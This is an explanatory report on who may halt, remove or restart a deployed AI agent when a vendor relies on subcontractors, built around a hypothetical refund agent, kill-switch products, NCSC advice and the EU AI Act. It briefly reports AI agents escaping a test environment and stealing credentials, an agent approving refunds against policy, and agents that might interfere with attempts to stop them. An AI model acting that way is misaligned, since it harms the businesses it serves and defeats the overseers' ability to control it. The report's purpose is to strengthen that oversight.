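# Who may stop or remove a deployed AI agent when the vendor uses subcontractors

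## The parties to a deployed agent and the ways of stopping it

An AI agent is an AI model joined to a program that lets it act through accounts, files and software tools. Businesses use agents to answer customers, change records, place orders and make payments. Such an agent usually depends on several firms: the one whose system it works in, the one that sold it, the laboratory that trained the model, and often another whose staff watch it run. If the agent starts doing damage, someone has to stop it, but the firm able to do so may not be entitled to.

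NIST, the US standards agency, uses nearly the same definition. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. NIST asked only about agents that can make lasting changes outside their own software, which excludes a chatbot that just answers questions.

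The model and the program are separate, and the ways of stopping an agent depend on that. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a draft article on the law of halting AI systems, uses the example of an email. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the email is sent only when the program that holds the account carries out that request. A refund works the same way. The model writes that a customer should get €40 back, and the program makes the payment by presenting its credential (a password, key or token that the payment system accepts).

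Stopping the agent therefore doesn't require persuading the model. The program is ordinary software, and someone can stop it by revoking its credential, closing its account or cutting its connection. Even if the model writes out a plan to resist being switched off, the plan has no effect until a program executes it. What Perez calls "the program" is in practice several pieces, including the software that drives the model, the connectors through which it reaches its tools, and the services at the other end. Different firms may run these pieces, so there are several places to intervene, though a stop at one may leave the others working. These measures also depend on the agent having no other way in, since revoking one credential does little if the agent has found another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their test environment. *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), a trade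 analysis from SiliconANGLE, reports that they stole credentials in the process.

### A refund agent and the firms behind it

A hypothetical parcel company runs a platform where customers track deliveries and complain about lost ones. A vendor supplies the company with an agent that handles refunds. The agent is built on a laboratory's model, and the vendor subcontracts the night monitoring. At 02:00 the agent starts paying mistaken refunds, 200 an hour at €40 each, and a night monitor employed by the subcontractor notices. The loss is €8,000 an hour, or €48,000 if nobody acts until the parcel company's office opens at 08:00.

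Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity, described to the Korean outlet Digital Today a customer-service agent that had ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. She attributed such failures to unexpected situations interacting with automated decisions rather than to a technical defect.

The parcel company is the platform operator ("operator" for short), the organisation that runs the system on which the agent acts and controls access to that system. It gave the agent its account and can close that account, but it usually cannot inspect the agent's program to find out why the refunds are going out.

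The vendor supplies the agent under a contract with the operator, configures it, and runs it on its own servers or on machines rented from a cloud company. The vendor can narrow the agent's settings, pause it or shut it down.

The model developer is the laboratory that makes the model and usually serves it over the internet, answering each request the program sends. It can stop the agent by no longer answering, but cutting off the vendor would probably disable the vendor's agents at other clients too. The laboratory also has few ways to tell whether a parcel refund is wrong.

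The subcontractor is a firm that the vendor hires, usually with no direct contract with the operator. Its employees, the subcontracted staff, configure, monitor or support the agent. The vendor decides what access they have, which may include a pause button on a dashboard or be limited to a screen and a telephone number. Both firms also have policies on which of their own employees may log in to which systems and who may act without a manager's approval. When discussing those policies, this report uses "contractor" for whichever firm made them.

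Knowledge of an agent's risks, like control over it, is divided among several firms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) follows a model from its developer to the business that uses it. The developer knows the model's limits and common failures but not how others will use it. The firms in between customise the model and are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The business using it knows its own use best but may not know about weaknesses that a firm earlier in the chain has already found. Commercial secrecy causes some of this ignorance, but some risks belong to no single firm and appear only when the parts are combined. For example, the parcel company might reword its refund policy in a way that is clear to people but that the vendor's program misinterprets. The paper concludes that no single entity controls the whole chain.

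The names for these parties vary, and two of them, "deployer" and "operator", cause confusion. In the EU's AI Act, the "deployer" is the organisation that uses an AI system, here the parcel company. Reed and colleagues call that organisation the "user" and keep "deployer" for the firm in between that adapts the model, here the vendor. The Act places the duty to suspend use of a risky system on the deployer, so a reader who had Reed and colleagues' meaning in mind would assign that duty to the vendor instead of the parcel company. Perez uses "operator" for firms that run cloud infrastructure, while in American chatbot statutes it means the company that offers the chatbot. In Korea's AI law, a "business operator" can be either a developer or a firm that builds AI into its own services. Here, "operator" always means the organisation that runs the platform.

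| Term used here | In the refund example | In the EU AI Act | In Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | the laboratory | provider of the model | developer |
| Vendor | the firm that sells the refund agent | provider of the AI system | deployer |
| Platform operator | the parcel company | deployer | user |
| Subcontractor | the firm that watches at night | no separate role | no separate role |

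The party in the bottom row is the hardest to classify. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the Act's chain as model provider, system provider and deployer, and a firm that only monitors the agent for the vendor is none of these. Reed and colleagues allow for several deployers working in sequence or in parallel, but all of these deployers adapt the technology or pass it on. Neither scheme names the night monitor's employer, though the monitor may be the only person awake who can see the refunds.

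### Halt, removal and restart

A halt is a temporary stop to some or all of what the agent is doing. At the parcel company, a halt could suspend the agent's permission to pay refunds while it keeps answering questions about late deliveries. Removal is the lasting withdrawal of the agent, including its accounts, credentials and scheduled tasks.

The definition includes that list because, as Perez points out, a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and someone can restart a program on another server after the first one goes down. If the parcel company halts the refund agent on Tuesday but leaves its credential valid, the agent may be paying refunds again on Wednesday without anyone having decided that it should.

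Restart is the decision that a halted agent may run again. It generally takes more knowledge than a halt. A monitor can detect at 02:00 that far too many refunds are going out. Before the agent restarts, somebody has to establish what went wrong, which refunds were correct and which other records the agent changed. SiliconANGLE describes an agent that alters a customer record, triggers a payment and sends the customer a message, some of it correctly and some not. Restoring a backup does not separate the valid changes from the invalid ones, and reversing all of them destroys legitimate work. The computers may therefore be running again while the business still cannot trust its records. For this reason, the analysis recommends that the customer, in this example the parcel company, decide in advance who can authorise the business to resume.

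### Capacity, authority and responsibility

Stop capacity is the practical ability to make the agent cease acting. Stop authority is the recognised right to order or carry out a stop, whether it comes from law, a contract or an internal rule. Responsibility for harm concerns who has to answer for the damage and who pays for it. (SiliconANGLE splits this further, into accountability for the result and liability for the cost, and uses "responsibility" for the mere performance of a task, such as watching a screen.)

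Anyone standing near an escalator is able to press the red stop button and, in an emergency, is allowed to. Even that does not guarantee a stop. Perez recounts how, at a station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine; the man died ten days later. With AI agents, the parties able to stop the agent are often not the ones authorized to do so.

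In one case, a stranger with no authority over an agent was able to stop it by changing his display name to match its owner's and giving it instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. It had checked only the name and the tone of the conversation. The case is a reason to verify who gives a stop order, and a vendor that accepts stop orders by telephone from a subcontractor's night shift needs to do the same.

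The US government was in the opposite position on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials could give the order, but only Anthropic could carry it out. Because the company could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, with global redeployment on 1 July, after training a filter against the method of bypassing its safeguards that had prompted the order. The case is an imperfect example of authority, because the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, and Anthropic obeyed while disputing it. It shows more clearly who had the capacity to withdraw the models, since the order took effect through Anthropic's own controls.

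Responsibility can fall on someone who has no control over the agent. Perez uses the term "liability sponge", from the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang, for the frontline human who takes the blame for an automated system without controlling it. The night monitor is an obvious candidate, because their name is on the shift log but they may have no way to stop the agent. Companies can be put in the same position. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end-users who lack practical control.

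The firm that is liable to a customer need not be the firm that can turn the agent off. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, a tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses the case and reasons from apparent authority, meaning that a customer may reasonably rely on a chatbot that carries the company's brand and serves customers in an official role. On that reasoning, it does not matter to the passenger which firm could have turned the chatbot off.

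An operator can usually defend its own platform without anyone's help. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was the target of the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026. It detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. But blocking the agents on its own systems gave Hugging Face no control over them at their source.

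### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that stopping an agent is a practice institutions have to organise, so it is wrong to picture it as a device like a "kill switch". He breaks the practice into four questions. He mainly has regulators and courts in mind, but he accepts that authority to stop an agent may also rest on contract, and all four questions apply to the parcel company at 02:00.

Ways of stopping an agent differ in where they halt it, how fast they work and what else they damage. Withdrawing the refund permission does less harm than closing the agent's account, but this is possible only if the permission is a separate setting. AI operations specialists told Digital Today that stopping such a system involves much more than closing an application, because several workflows have to be halted at the same time.

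IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* presents the choice of who may stop a deployed agent as one between the vendor and the customer's chief information officer. SiliconANGLE, discussing who can actually stop the process at three in the morning, adds the service partner. Wang (2026) observes in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the developer knows the model best, whoever runs the program sees its actions most directly, and a monitoring product may keep the fullest record, but that none of this entitles any of them to decide. Wang would give the final say over an action to the organisation that authorises it and bears the consequences, and warns that a developer with that power would have "authority without consequence". He works at a private company and is arguing for a particular control scheme, and he considers only the laboratory and the business that uses the agent,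 not a vendor's night-shift subcontractor.

The only evidence for stopping the agent is that its refunds are, or seem to be, wrong. Nothing looks like a break-in, because the agent has a valid account and is using a permission that the parcel company gave it. A depot fire could also produce 200 refunds an hour, all of them due. If the monitor halts the agent and the refunds prove genuine, the stop was a mistake, and customers with valid claims wait until morning. If the monitor waits to be sure, the parcel company pays out €8,000 an hour in refunds it may not owe.

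A passer-by's knowledge is enough to stop the escalator. For AI agents, Perez finds that knowledge of the danger is divided among the developer, the deployer and the user, and that the law has no means of combining it. The monitor sees the payments but may never have read the refund policy. The people who wrote the policy are asleep, and the vendor's engineers know the program but not what happened at the depots yesterday.

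The four answers may well be four different people. According to Perez, whoever has legal authority to halt an agent may lack the means, whoever best recognises the danger may have neither, and whoever profits from the agent may have no incentive to interrupt it. Suppose the monitor has to ring a manager at the subcontractor, who rings the vendor, who rings the parcel company. If the calls take forty-five minutes, the agent pays another 150 refunds, worth €6,000, in the meantime.

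## Where an agent can be stopped, and what keeps running

The refund agent needs five things to work: access to the model, the program that runs it, credentials, network connections, and an account on the parcel company's platform. Taking away any one of them should end the refunds, but not necessarily at once, because an agent can start things that continue without it. Suppose four such things are outstanding when the night monitor notices the problem at 02:00. The agent has a token, a temporary credential that the payment company will accept until 02:33. It has scheduled a batch of 50 more refunds for 04:00. It has emailed a depot asking it to write off a pallet of parcels as lost. It has also passed the claims from one region to a second agent, which has its own credentials.

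### Access to the model

An agent must send a request to the model for each new decision. The model developer can refuse to answer, or the vendor can withdraw the key that the agent's program uses to reach the model. Some companies also send their agents' requests through a gateway, a server that inspects the traffic between agents and models, and can block them there. Any of these should stop the agent from making new decisions within a minute or so.

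OpenAI reports in *Control Room*, a post of 9 November 2026, that a central system of that name halts model output on its research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, gets an identification number when it starts and attaches it to every request. Before the model answers, the software that runs it checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, every request with that number fails, whichever model or server it goes to. The French technology site Clubic explains in *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* that an engineer or an automatic monitor can give the order, and that other jobs continue as normal. A vendor could get a similar effect by using a separate key for each client, which would let it cut off the parcel company's agent without stopping other clients' agents.

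The delay occurs because the system temporarily stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, and a job can continue briefly on one that predates the order. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Raj also reports that the company placed the check next to the model because researchers constantly change the code of their experiments, whereas the software that runs the models is more uniform and centralised. An agent vendor has much the same reason not to rely on a pause function inside the agent's own program.

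If Control Room goes down, OpenAI's servers reject all requests until it returns. OpenAI loses some time when this interrupts an experiment. A vendor with the same rule would halt its agents at every client whenever its stop service crashed, so it would have to choose which functions should stop by default. The agents should probably stop paying refunds but keep telling customers where their parcels are.

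The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. The Spanish-language outlet Diario TI describes a September training run in which an agent reached an outside chatbot that should have been off limits (*OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*). A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But the automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not happen, there was confusion about whether to end the run, and two and a half hours passed before someone ended it by hand.

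Control Room covers only research, so it doesn't apply to a refund agent that uses OpenAI's commercial service. OpenAI can take down deployed models in other ways, but Diario TI notes that the company has not said how long they take. No independent party has verified the 35-second figure.

On 3 November 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike launched an "AI Kill Switch" for businesses. According to its press release, an authorised administrator can terminate a running agent, keep it from restarting and cut off its network access, and the system logs every action. However, the release states that termination works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint" (the machine on which the agent runs). EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the company is still developing controls for endpoints, cloud environments,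 identities, apps and browsers. So for now the product mainly keeps an agent from reaching its model.

A gateway can block only what passes through it. In a second release, CrowdStrike (2026) warns that network-only tools miss an agent whose model runs locally. A gateway at the parcel company would also miss the refund agent, because the agent's requests leave from the vendor's servers. The vendor would have to buy the Kill Switch and make the night monitor an administrator.

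Without the model, the program can still carry out the last instructions it received. The 04:00 batch goes ahead because the names and amounts are already in the file and no further decision is needed. The agent may also keep issuing new refunds if the vendor has arranged for another laboratory's model to take over when the first one doesn't respond. This backup is a sensible precaution against outages, but it makes the agent harder to stop in an emergency.

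### The program that runs the agent

The vendor runs the program and can pause or kill it. When paused, the agent often finishes its current task first. If that task is a list of 300 claims, finishing takes up to an hour and a half at 200 refunds an hour. Killing the program takes seconds but may interrupt a refund after the agent pays the customer and before it enters the payment in the customer's record. An employee who sees no entry may pay the customer again.

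A killed program may also come back, because hosting software often restarts crashed programs and treats killed ones the same way unless the vendor changes the setting. CrowdStrike lists preventing a relaunch as a separate function. Its first release limits the function to a chosen machine or group of machines, while its second describes it as working across the organisation. The difference matters to a vendor that runs copies of the agent in several places.

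TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes the main features of switches that several other companies sell for this purpose. JetStream Security's switch disables one agent without disrupting other AI workflows, which would suit a vendor with many clients. Straiker's can suspend an agent, revoke its access to particular tools or data, or take it offline. Trust3 AI's can also trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. An automatic trigger avoids the wait for a human decision, though a depot fire might also set it off. An agent may interfere with an attempt to stop it, so the vendor should keep the switch outside the agent's permissions.

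Shutting down the program does not stop the second agent, which runs separately and keeps paying refunds in its region. If the vendor's program holds the schedule for the 04:00 batch, the batch stays unpaid while the program is down. But if the agent has already submitted the batch to the payment company, the money goes out on time.

### Its credentials

Whoever issued a credential can revoke it, and usually the customer who holds the account can too. The payment company can therefore revoke the credential used for refunds, and the parcel company can usually do so through the payment company's online settings. If the vendor opened the payment account, the parcel company has to ask the vendor to revoke it.

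How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how the receiving system checks credentials. Some systems look up the credential each time an agent uses it, so revocation works at once. Others skip the lookup to save time and accept any token that has a genuine signature and has not expired. If the parcel company revokes the agent's main key at 02:03, the agent can't obtain a new token, but it can keep using its current one until 02:33 and issue another 100 refunds. With five minutes left on the token, it would have issued about 17.

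In a May 2026 post that New Business reprinted, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, recommends temporary credentials where possible, and the least access an agent needs for the shortest time. Separate credentials also help, because if the parcel company's own staff pay refunds with the same key as the agent, revoking that key stops the staff too.

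Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which TechRadar counts among the tools that can block an agent, works through permissions. Many companies manage their employees' log-ins with Entra, and Agent ID gives agents identities there too, so an administrator can block an agent much as they would block a former employee. The parcel company could use it to block the vendor's agent only if the agent signs in through Entra, and only from systems that rely on Entra to decide who gets in. The block wouldn't shut down the vendor's program or disable a key that the payment company issued separately.

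The second agent needs a revocation of its own, though for a halt it is enough to suspend its credentials.

### Its network connections

The vendor, or the cloud company that rents it servers, can block the program's outgoing traffic. The parcel company can refuse traffic from the vendor's addresses. Either change takes a minute or two once a network engineer starts work on it, though a connection that is already open may stay open until someone closes it.

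A block by the parcel company stops the agent's refunds only if the agent pays them through the platform. If the agent sends its instructions straight to the payment company, the block doesn't stop them, because they never cross the parcel company's network. The block may also stop delivery notifications to customers, since the vendor might be sending them from the same addresses.

Cutting a connection tends to postpone work rather than cancel it. Many programs save failed requests and retry them later, so the refunds that failed between 02:10 and 08:00 may all go out when an engineer restores the connection, unless someone deletes the saved requests first.

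The NCSC's later advice, from August 2026, is always to run agents inside a "robust sandbox", a closed-off environment that controls what they can communicate with on the machine and over the network. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports both this and a recommendation that owners whose agents contact other firms' systems make it as easy as possible for those firms to identify where the activity comes from. A sandbox lets the vendor cut every connection at a single boundary, including any it has forgotten about. Traceability helps outside firms reach whoever is responsible for an agent. Hugging Face could block the agents that attacked it in July 2026, but didn't know whom to call. A payment company that sees 200 unusual refunds an hour should be able to find the vendor's emergency number.

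### Its account on the platform

The best place for the parcel company to start is the agent's account on the company's platform, because only the company controls that account. An administrator can suspend the whole account or just the permission to pay refunds. If the platform checks permissions at every action, the next refund fails. If it checks them only at log-in, the administrator must also end the agent's current session. The owner of a large platform can do the same for many customers at once, as Salesforce did with the Drift chat agent in 2025.

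Suspending an agent's account works well only if the agent has an account to itself. Some businesses let an agent work through an employee's account, and suspending that account also locks out the employee. The NCSC's August advice is to give each agent its own identity, according to Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*. Staff also need to know which accounts an agent has, because they won't think to suspend one that nobody recorded. Acora, an IT services company, notes in *Is your business prepared to shut down an AI agent* that businesses have often deployed agents without the checks they apply when an employee joins, changes jobs or leaves.

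The second agent keeps its own account, and the 04:00 batch may already be with the payment company. The suspension should come first, because it stops most of the money and requires nobody's help. The vendor can then pause both agents while the payment company cancels the batch. None of the five stops can withdraw the instruction emailed to the depot once someone has read it, so somebody has to ring the depot before the morning shift throws the parcels away.

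### What an hour's delay costs

At 200 refunds an hour and €40 each, every minute of delay costs about €133. The chain of calls in the earlier example took forty-five minutes. If the person at the end of the chain needs another fifteen to get to a computer, log in and check what they were told, the delay is an hour. A monitor who can suspend the refund permission directly might need three minutes to look at a few refunds and do it.

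| Course of events | Time until refunds stop | Refunds paid | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop at Control Room's maximum delay | 35 seconds | 2 | €80 |
| Direct stop by the monitor | 3 minutes | 10 | €400 |
| Key revoked after 3 minutes, token valid until 02:33 | 33 minutes | 110 | €4,400 |
| Escalation through subcontractor and vendor | 60 minutes | 200 | €8,000 |
| A delay as long as OpenAI's in September | 2.5 hours | 500 | €20,000 |

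Letting the monitor act saves €7,600. A faster switch would save at most another €320, so the parcel company should decide who may stop the agent before it spends money on a faster switch. The token deserves more attention because it makes a three-minute stop cost more than half as much as the full hour of calls.

The monitor can make the same calls after the halt, when delay no longer costs €133 a minute. If the calls reveal the depot fire, the parcel company can still pay any claims that prove genuine.

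These figures start from the moment the monitor notices. If noticing takes fifteen minutes, either route costs another €2,000, and so does the 04:00 batch if nobody cancels it. A limit in the platform can restrict the loss before anyone notices. If the platform requires a person's approval after fifty refunds in an hour, the agent reaches that limit after fifteen minutes, and the loss in that hour can't exceed €2,000 unless somebody approves more.

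### The NCSC's advice on emergency stops

The NCSC published its advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models did things that nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow. Under the advice, an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt the agent's activity immediately, whether it detects an incident itself or hears of it from someone else. A three-minute delay might meet that standard, but an hour of telephone calls would not.

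The NCSC advises organisations to prepare for this before they deploy anything, starting with how much autonomy the agent needs. Heaton lists agents that only make suggestions, agents that act once a person has approved each step, and agents that act alone. The more freely an agent acts, the stronger its controls should be. The refund agent belongs in the last group at night, because the monitor watches the payments but doesn't approve them. Organisations should then work out what could go wrong with the agent's prompts, tools, networks and the services it can reach, without relying on the safeguards inside the model. For the parcel company and the vendor, much of that work would also serve as a list of places where the agent can be stopped.

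The advice is for organisations that build or operate agents. In the refund example that could mean both the vendor and the parcel company, and each may assume that the other can shut the agent down. The NCSC's guidance of May 2026 is more helpful here. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that it tells teams to establish before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. In the text that New Business carries, the guidance adds that the people responsible should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". Incentives matter for subcontractors because, if the subcontractor loses part of its fee whenever the agent is down, the night monitor may have a good reason not to stop it even when able to.

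Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a software security company that builds agents, compared deploying an agent to taking on a user who works nights and weekends. He told Professional Security that "someone has to be able to stop it immediately, without a meeting".

A business may not need an agent for some tasks. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote with the NCSC and agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work. A fixed rule that refunds any parcel missing for ten days would be easier to switch off than an agent, and it wouldn't take other actions, such as emailing the depot.

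### A shutdown drill

The firms have to stop an agent on purpose and time how long the stop takes, because a written plan won't show whether the night monitor's password works. A drill for the refund agent could go as follows.

1. The parcel company and the vendor list everything the agent can use and everything that acts on its behalf, including scheduled tasks and other agents. Beside each entry they put the name of someone who can cut it off at night, and a deputy.
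2. They agree on a trigger, such as fifty refunds in fifteen minutes when no depot has reported an incident.
3. The vendor sets up a copy of the agent with test accounts and no real money. It gives the copy a valid token, a scheduled batch, a message to a test depot and a second agent, because a copy with nothing outstanding would stop cleanly and prove little.
4. During an ordinary night shift, an organiser makes the copy pay bad refunds. The subcontracted staff know that drills take place but not when.
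5. The monitor responds by the real route. If that means asking someone else to stop the agent, that person confirms who is calling before acting.
6. The organiser watches the test payment records, since a dashboard may show "stopped" while money is still going out. The watch continues until the token has expired and the time for the scheduled batch has passed. The organiser also tries the old credentials, which should fail.
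7. The firms repeat the drill with something missing. The vendor's dashboard is down, for example, or the first person on the list doesn't answer.
8. Staff reconcile the records, looking for refunds that the stop interrupted halfway. They fix what failed and run the drill again, and they do so once more whenever the agent gets a new tool or the vendor changes subcontractors.

The organiser should record when the first bad refund went out, when the monitor noticed it, when someone gave the order to stop, and when the last refund went out. A long gap before the monitor notices calls for better alarms. If the monitor notices after two minutes but the order comes after fifty, the alarms are fine, and the monitor probably lacks permission to act or doesn't know they have it. If refunds continue for half an hour after the order, somebody should check how long the tokens last.

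## What the law says about who may order a stop

A drill can show that the night monitor is able to stop an agent, but whether the monitor is allowed to is partly a legal question. So far, the law deals mostly with companies. It requires some of them to supply AI systems that people can interrupt, or to suspend systems they use. In a few countries, officials can order a stop. The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering the monitor, because it requires the people who oversee certain systems to have authority.

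### The EU AI Act

The Act reserves most of its stop duties for "high-risk" systems, and the refund agent is probably not one. The high-risk list includes uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but not customer refunds. An agent that assigned the parcel company's delivery rounds to couriers according to their past performance would be high-risk, because the list includes allocating work based on individual behaviour. Suppose the company buys such an agent from the same vendor, the same subcontractor watches it at night, and at 02:00 it starts giving couriers rounds that would take fourteen hours to drive.

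The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply to uses on the list, including the courier agent, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as toys from 2 August 2028.

**Article 14(4)(e)** requires the provider, here the vendor, to supply a system designed so that its human overseers can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state. For the courier agent, it might mean going back to yesterday's rounds, since a halt that left the couriers with no rounds would cause its own problems. The vendor must also describe the oversight measures in its instructions for use, so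 the parcel company can check before signing whether there is a button and who can use it. The duty applies regardless of who employs the overseer, so if the parcel company relies on the night monitor as an overseer, a button that only the vendor's engineers can use is not enough.

**Article 26(2)** requires the deployer, here the parcel company, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so the company can use subcontracted staff, but it remains responsible for ensuring that they have authority. That is difficult when the monitor takes instructions from a firm with which the company has no contract. If the subcontractor forbids any stop without a manager's approval, and no manager is awake, the monitor has no practical authority. The parcel company would then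 probably be in breach because of a policy it did not write and may never have seen. A company that merely assumes the vendor has someone watching may not have assigned an overseer.

Article 26(5) requires the parcel company to monitor the courier agent on the basis of the vendor's instructions. If the company has reason to consider that the agent may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the vendor and the national market surveillance authority. Fourteen-hour rounds would meet this test because tired drivers have accidents. Losing €48,000 in mistaken refunds would not, even if refund agents were on the list.

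The subcontracted monitor sees the rounds at 02:00, but the parcel company may not hear of them until 08:00, after the couriers have left. The Act does not settle whether the company had "reason to consider" a risk during those six hours. A regulator could argue that a company overseeing a system through other people's staff is responsible for what those staff see. The company could reply that the monitor reported to the vendor, as the contracts required. The company can avoid this dispute by letting the monitor suspend the agent. Perez's broader criticism is that the vendor writes the instructions and the deployer has no independent way to find the risks they miss.

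**Article 20** requires the vendor, as provider, to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system, and to inform its deployers, if it has reason to consider that the system does not conform to the Act. Disabling the system could protect every client, whereas the parcel company's duty extends only to its own use. If the system conforms to the Act but is still dangerous, Article 20 requires the vendor to investigate the causes and inform the authorities once it knows of the risk, but does not expressly require it to switch the system off. The night monitor's observations count more clearly as the vendor's knowledge than as the parcel company's, because the vendor hired the monitor's employer.

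These duties can move between firms. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, normally becomes the provider. If the parcel company renamed the courier agent after itself, it could acquire the duty to disable a program that still runs on the vendor's servers, even though the vendor is better able to stop it. The vendor would owe the parcel company cooperation and technical access, but Perez notes that the Act ties this help mainly to proving that the system conforms.

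**Article 25(4)** requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with the firms that supply its tools, services and components. The agreements must cover the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Perez objects that the article does not cover what these firms owe each other when someone has to stop the system. A vendor could answer that it needs technical access to disable a system under Article 20, so the agreement should include that access. This reading is plausible for a laboratory that serves the model but weaker for the subcontractor, because having people watch a screen is not obviously a service "used or integrated" in the system. In any case, the parcel company is not a party to these agreements.

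**Article 93(1)(c)** applies to the general-purpose models that such systems run on, and the omnibus did not postpone it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a model developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The subcontractor has no role in this process. Using this power to deal with one courier agent would be drastic, since other businesses use the same model.

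National authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant high-risk system within fifteen working days at most, and the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system's use. A legal commentary on Mondaq, written for British businesses in July 2026, counts these as kill-switch powers but doubts how they would work against an AI hosted outside the EU. Perez takes the stricter view that no authority can operate the stop button that Article 14 requires. He says the human overseer, the deployer, the provider and the authority each have some power to halt a system. The Act sets the order in which they inform one another but not the order in which they act, and none of them has to confirm that the system has stopped.

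### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez looked for stopping requirements in forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement, but only three of those apply to a running system: Vietnam's AI law, the EU AI Act and an older Korean statute, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The other four apply to a service or its use. For example, if a customer alters a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, California's AI Transparency Act gives the provider ninety-six hours to revoke that customer's licence, while the system keeps running for everybody else.

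In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the central government and no institution exists to organise its use. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

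Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. State agencies can also require a suspension. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility in any national law he examined.

The figure of seven in forty slightly understates how much the law provides. Thirteen of the forty are American state statutes on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or corporate commitments. Counting the chatbot statutes as one and leaving out the nine gives seven in nineteen. Perez also excluded laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, some of which let officials suspend an automated vehicle's authorisation. Neither adjusting the count nor including these older laws would add to the three laws aimed at a running AI system.

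Perez also found that almost every instrument relies on what the regulated firm knows. A railway passenger can pull the alarm, but AI law gives bystanders no comparable role. The night monitor knows more than a bystander but is in much the same legal position unless the parcel company or the vendor has given them a role.

### The June 2026 directive against Anthropic

The United States has no law for halting a running AI system, but in June 2026 its government caused two models to be withdrawn within days of one's public release. Anthropic released that one, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. It was the same model as the other, Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme run with the government.

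On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had ninety minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic could not single out foreign users, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models were similarly capable, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

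Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the bypass, and the government validated the filter. Officials had loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June. Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 on 30 June and made it available worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

The government used export-control rules, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from reaching foreigners. The executive order on AI security that President Trump had signed on 2 June gave it no such power. The order provides for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government early access to models, and it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Voluntary arrangements can still influence what developers do. That same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the government's request.

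The directive controlled access to two models, and the government was not trying to stop any particular agent. If the refund agent had run on Fable 5, it would have lost its model on 12 June even though nobody had complained about a refund. It would have kept running if it had had a backup model from another laboratory.

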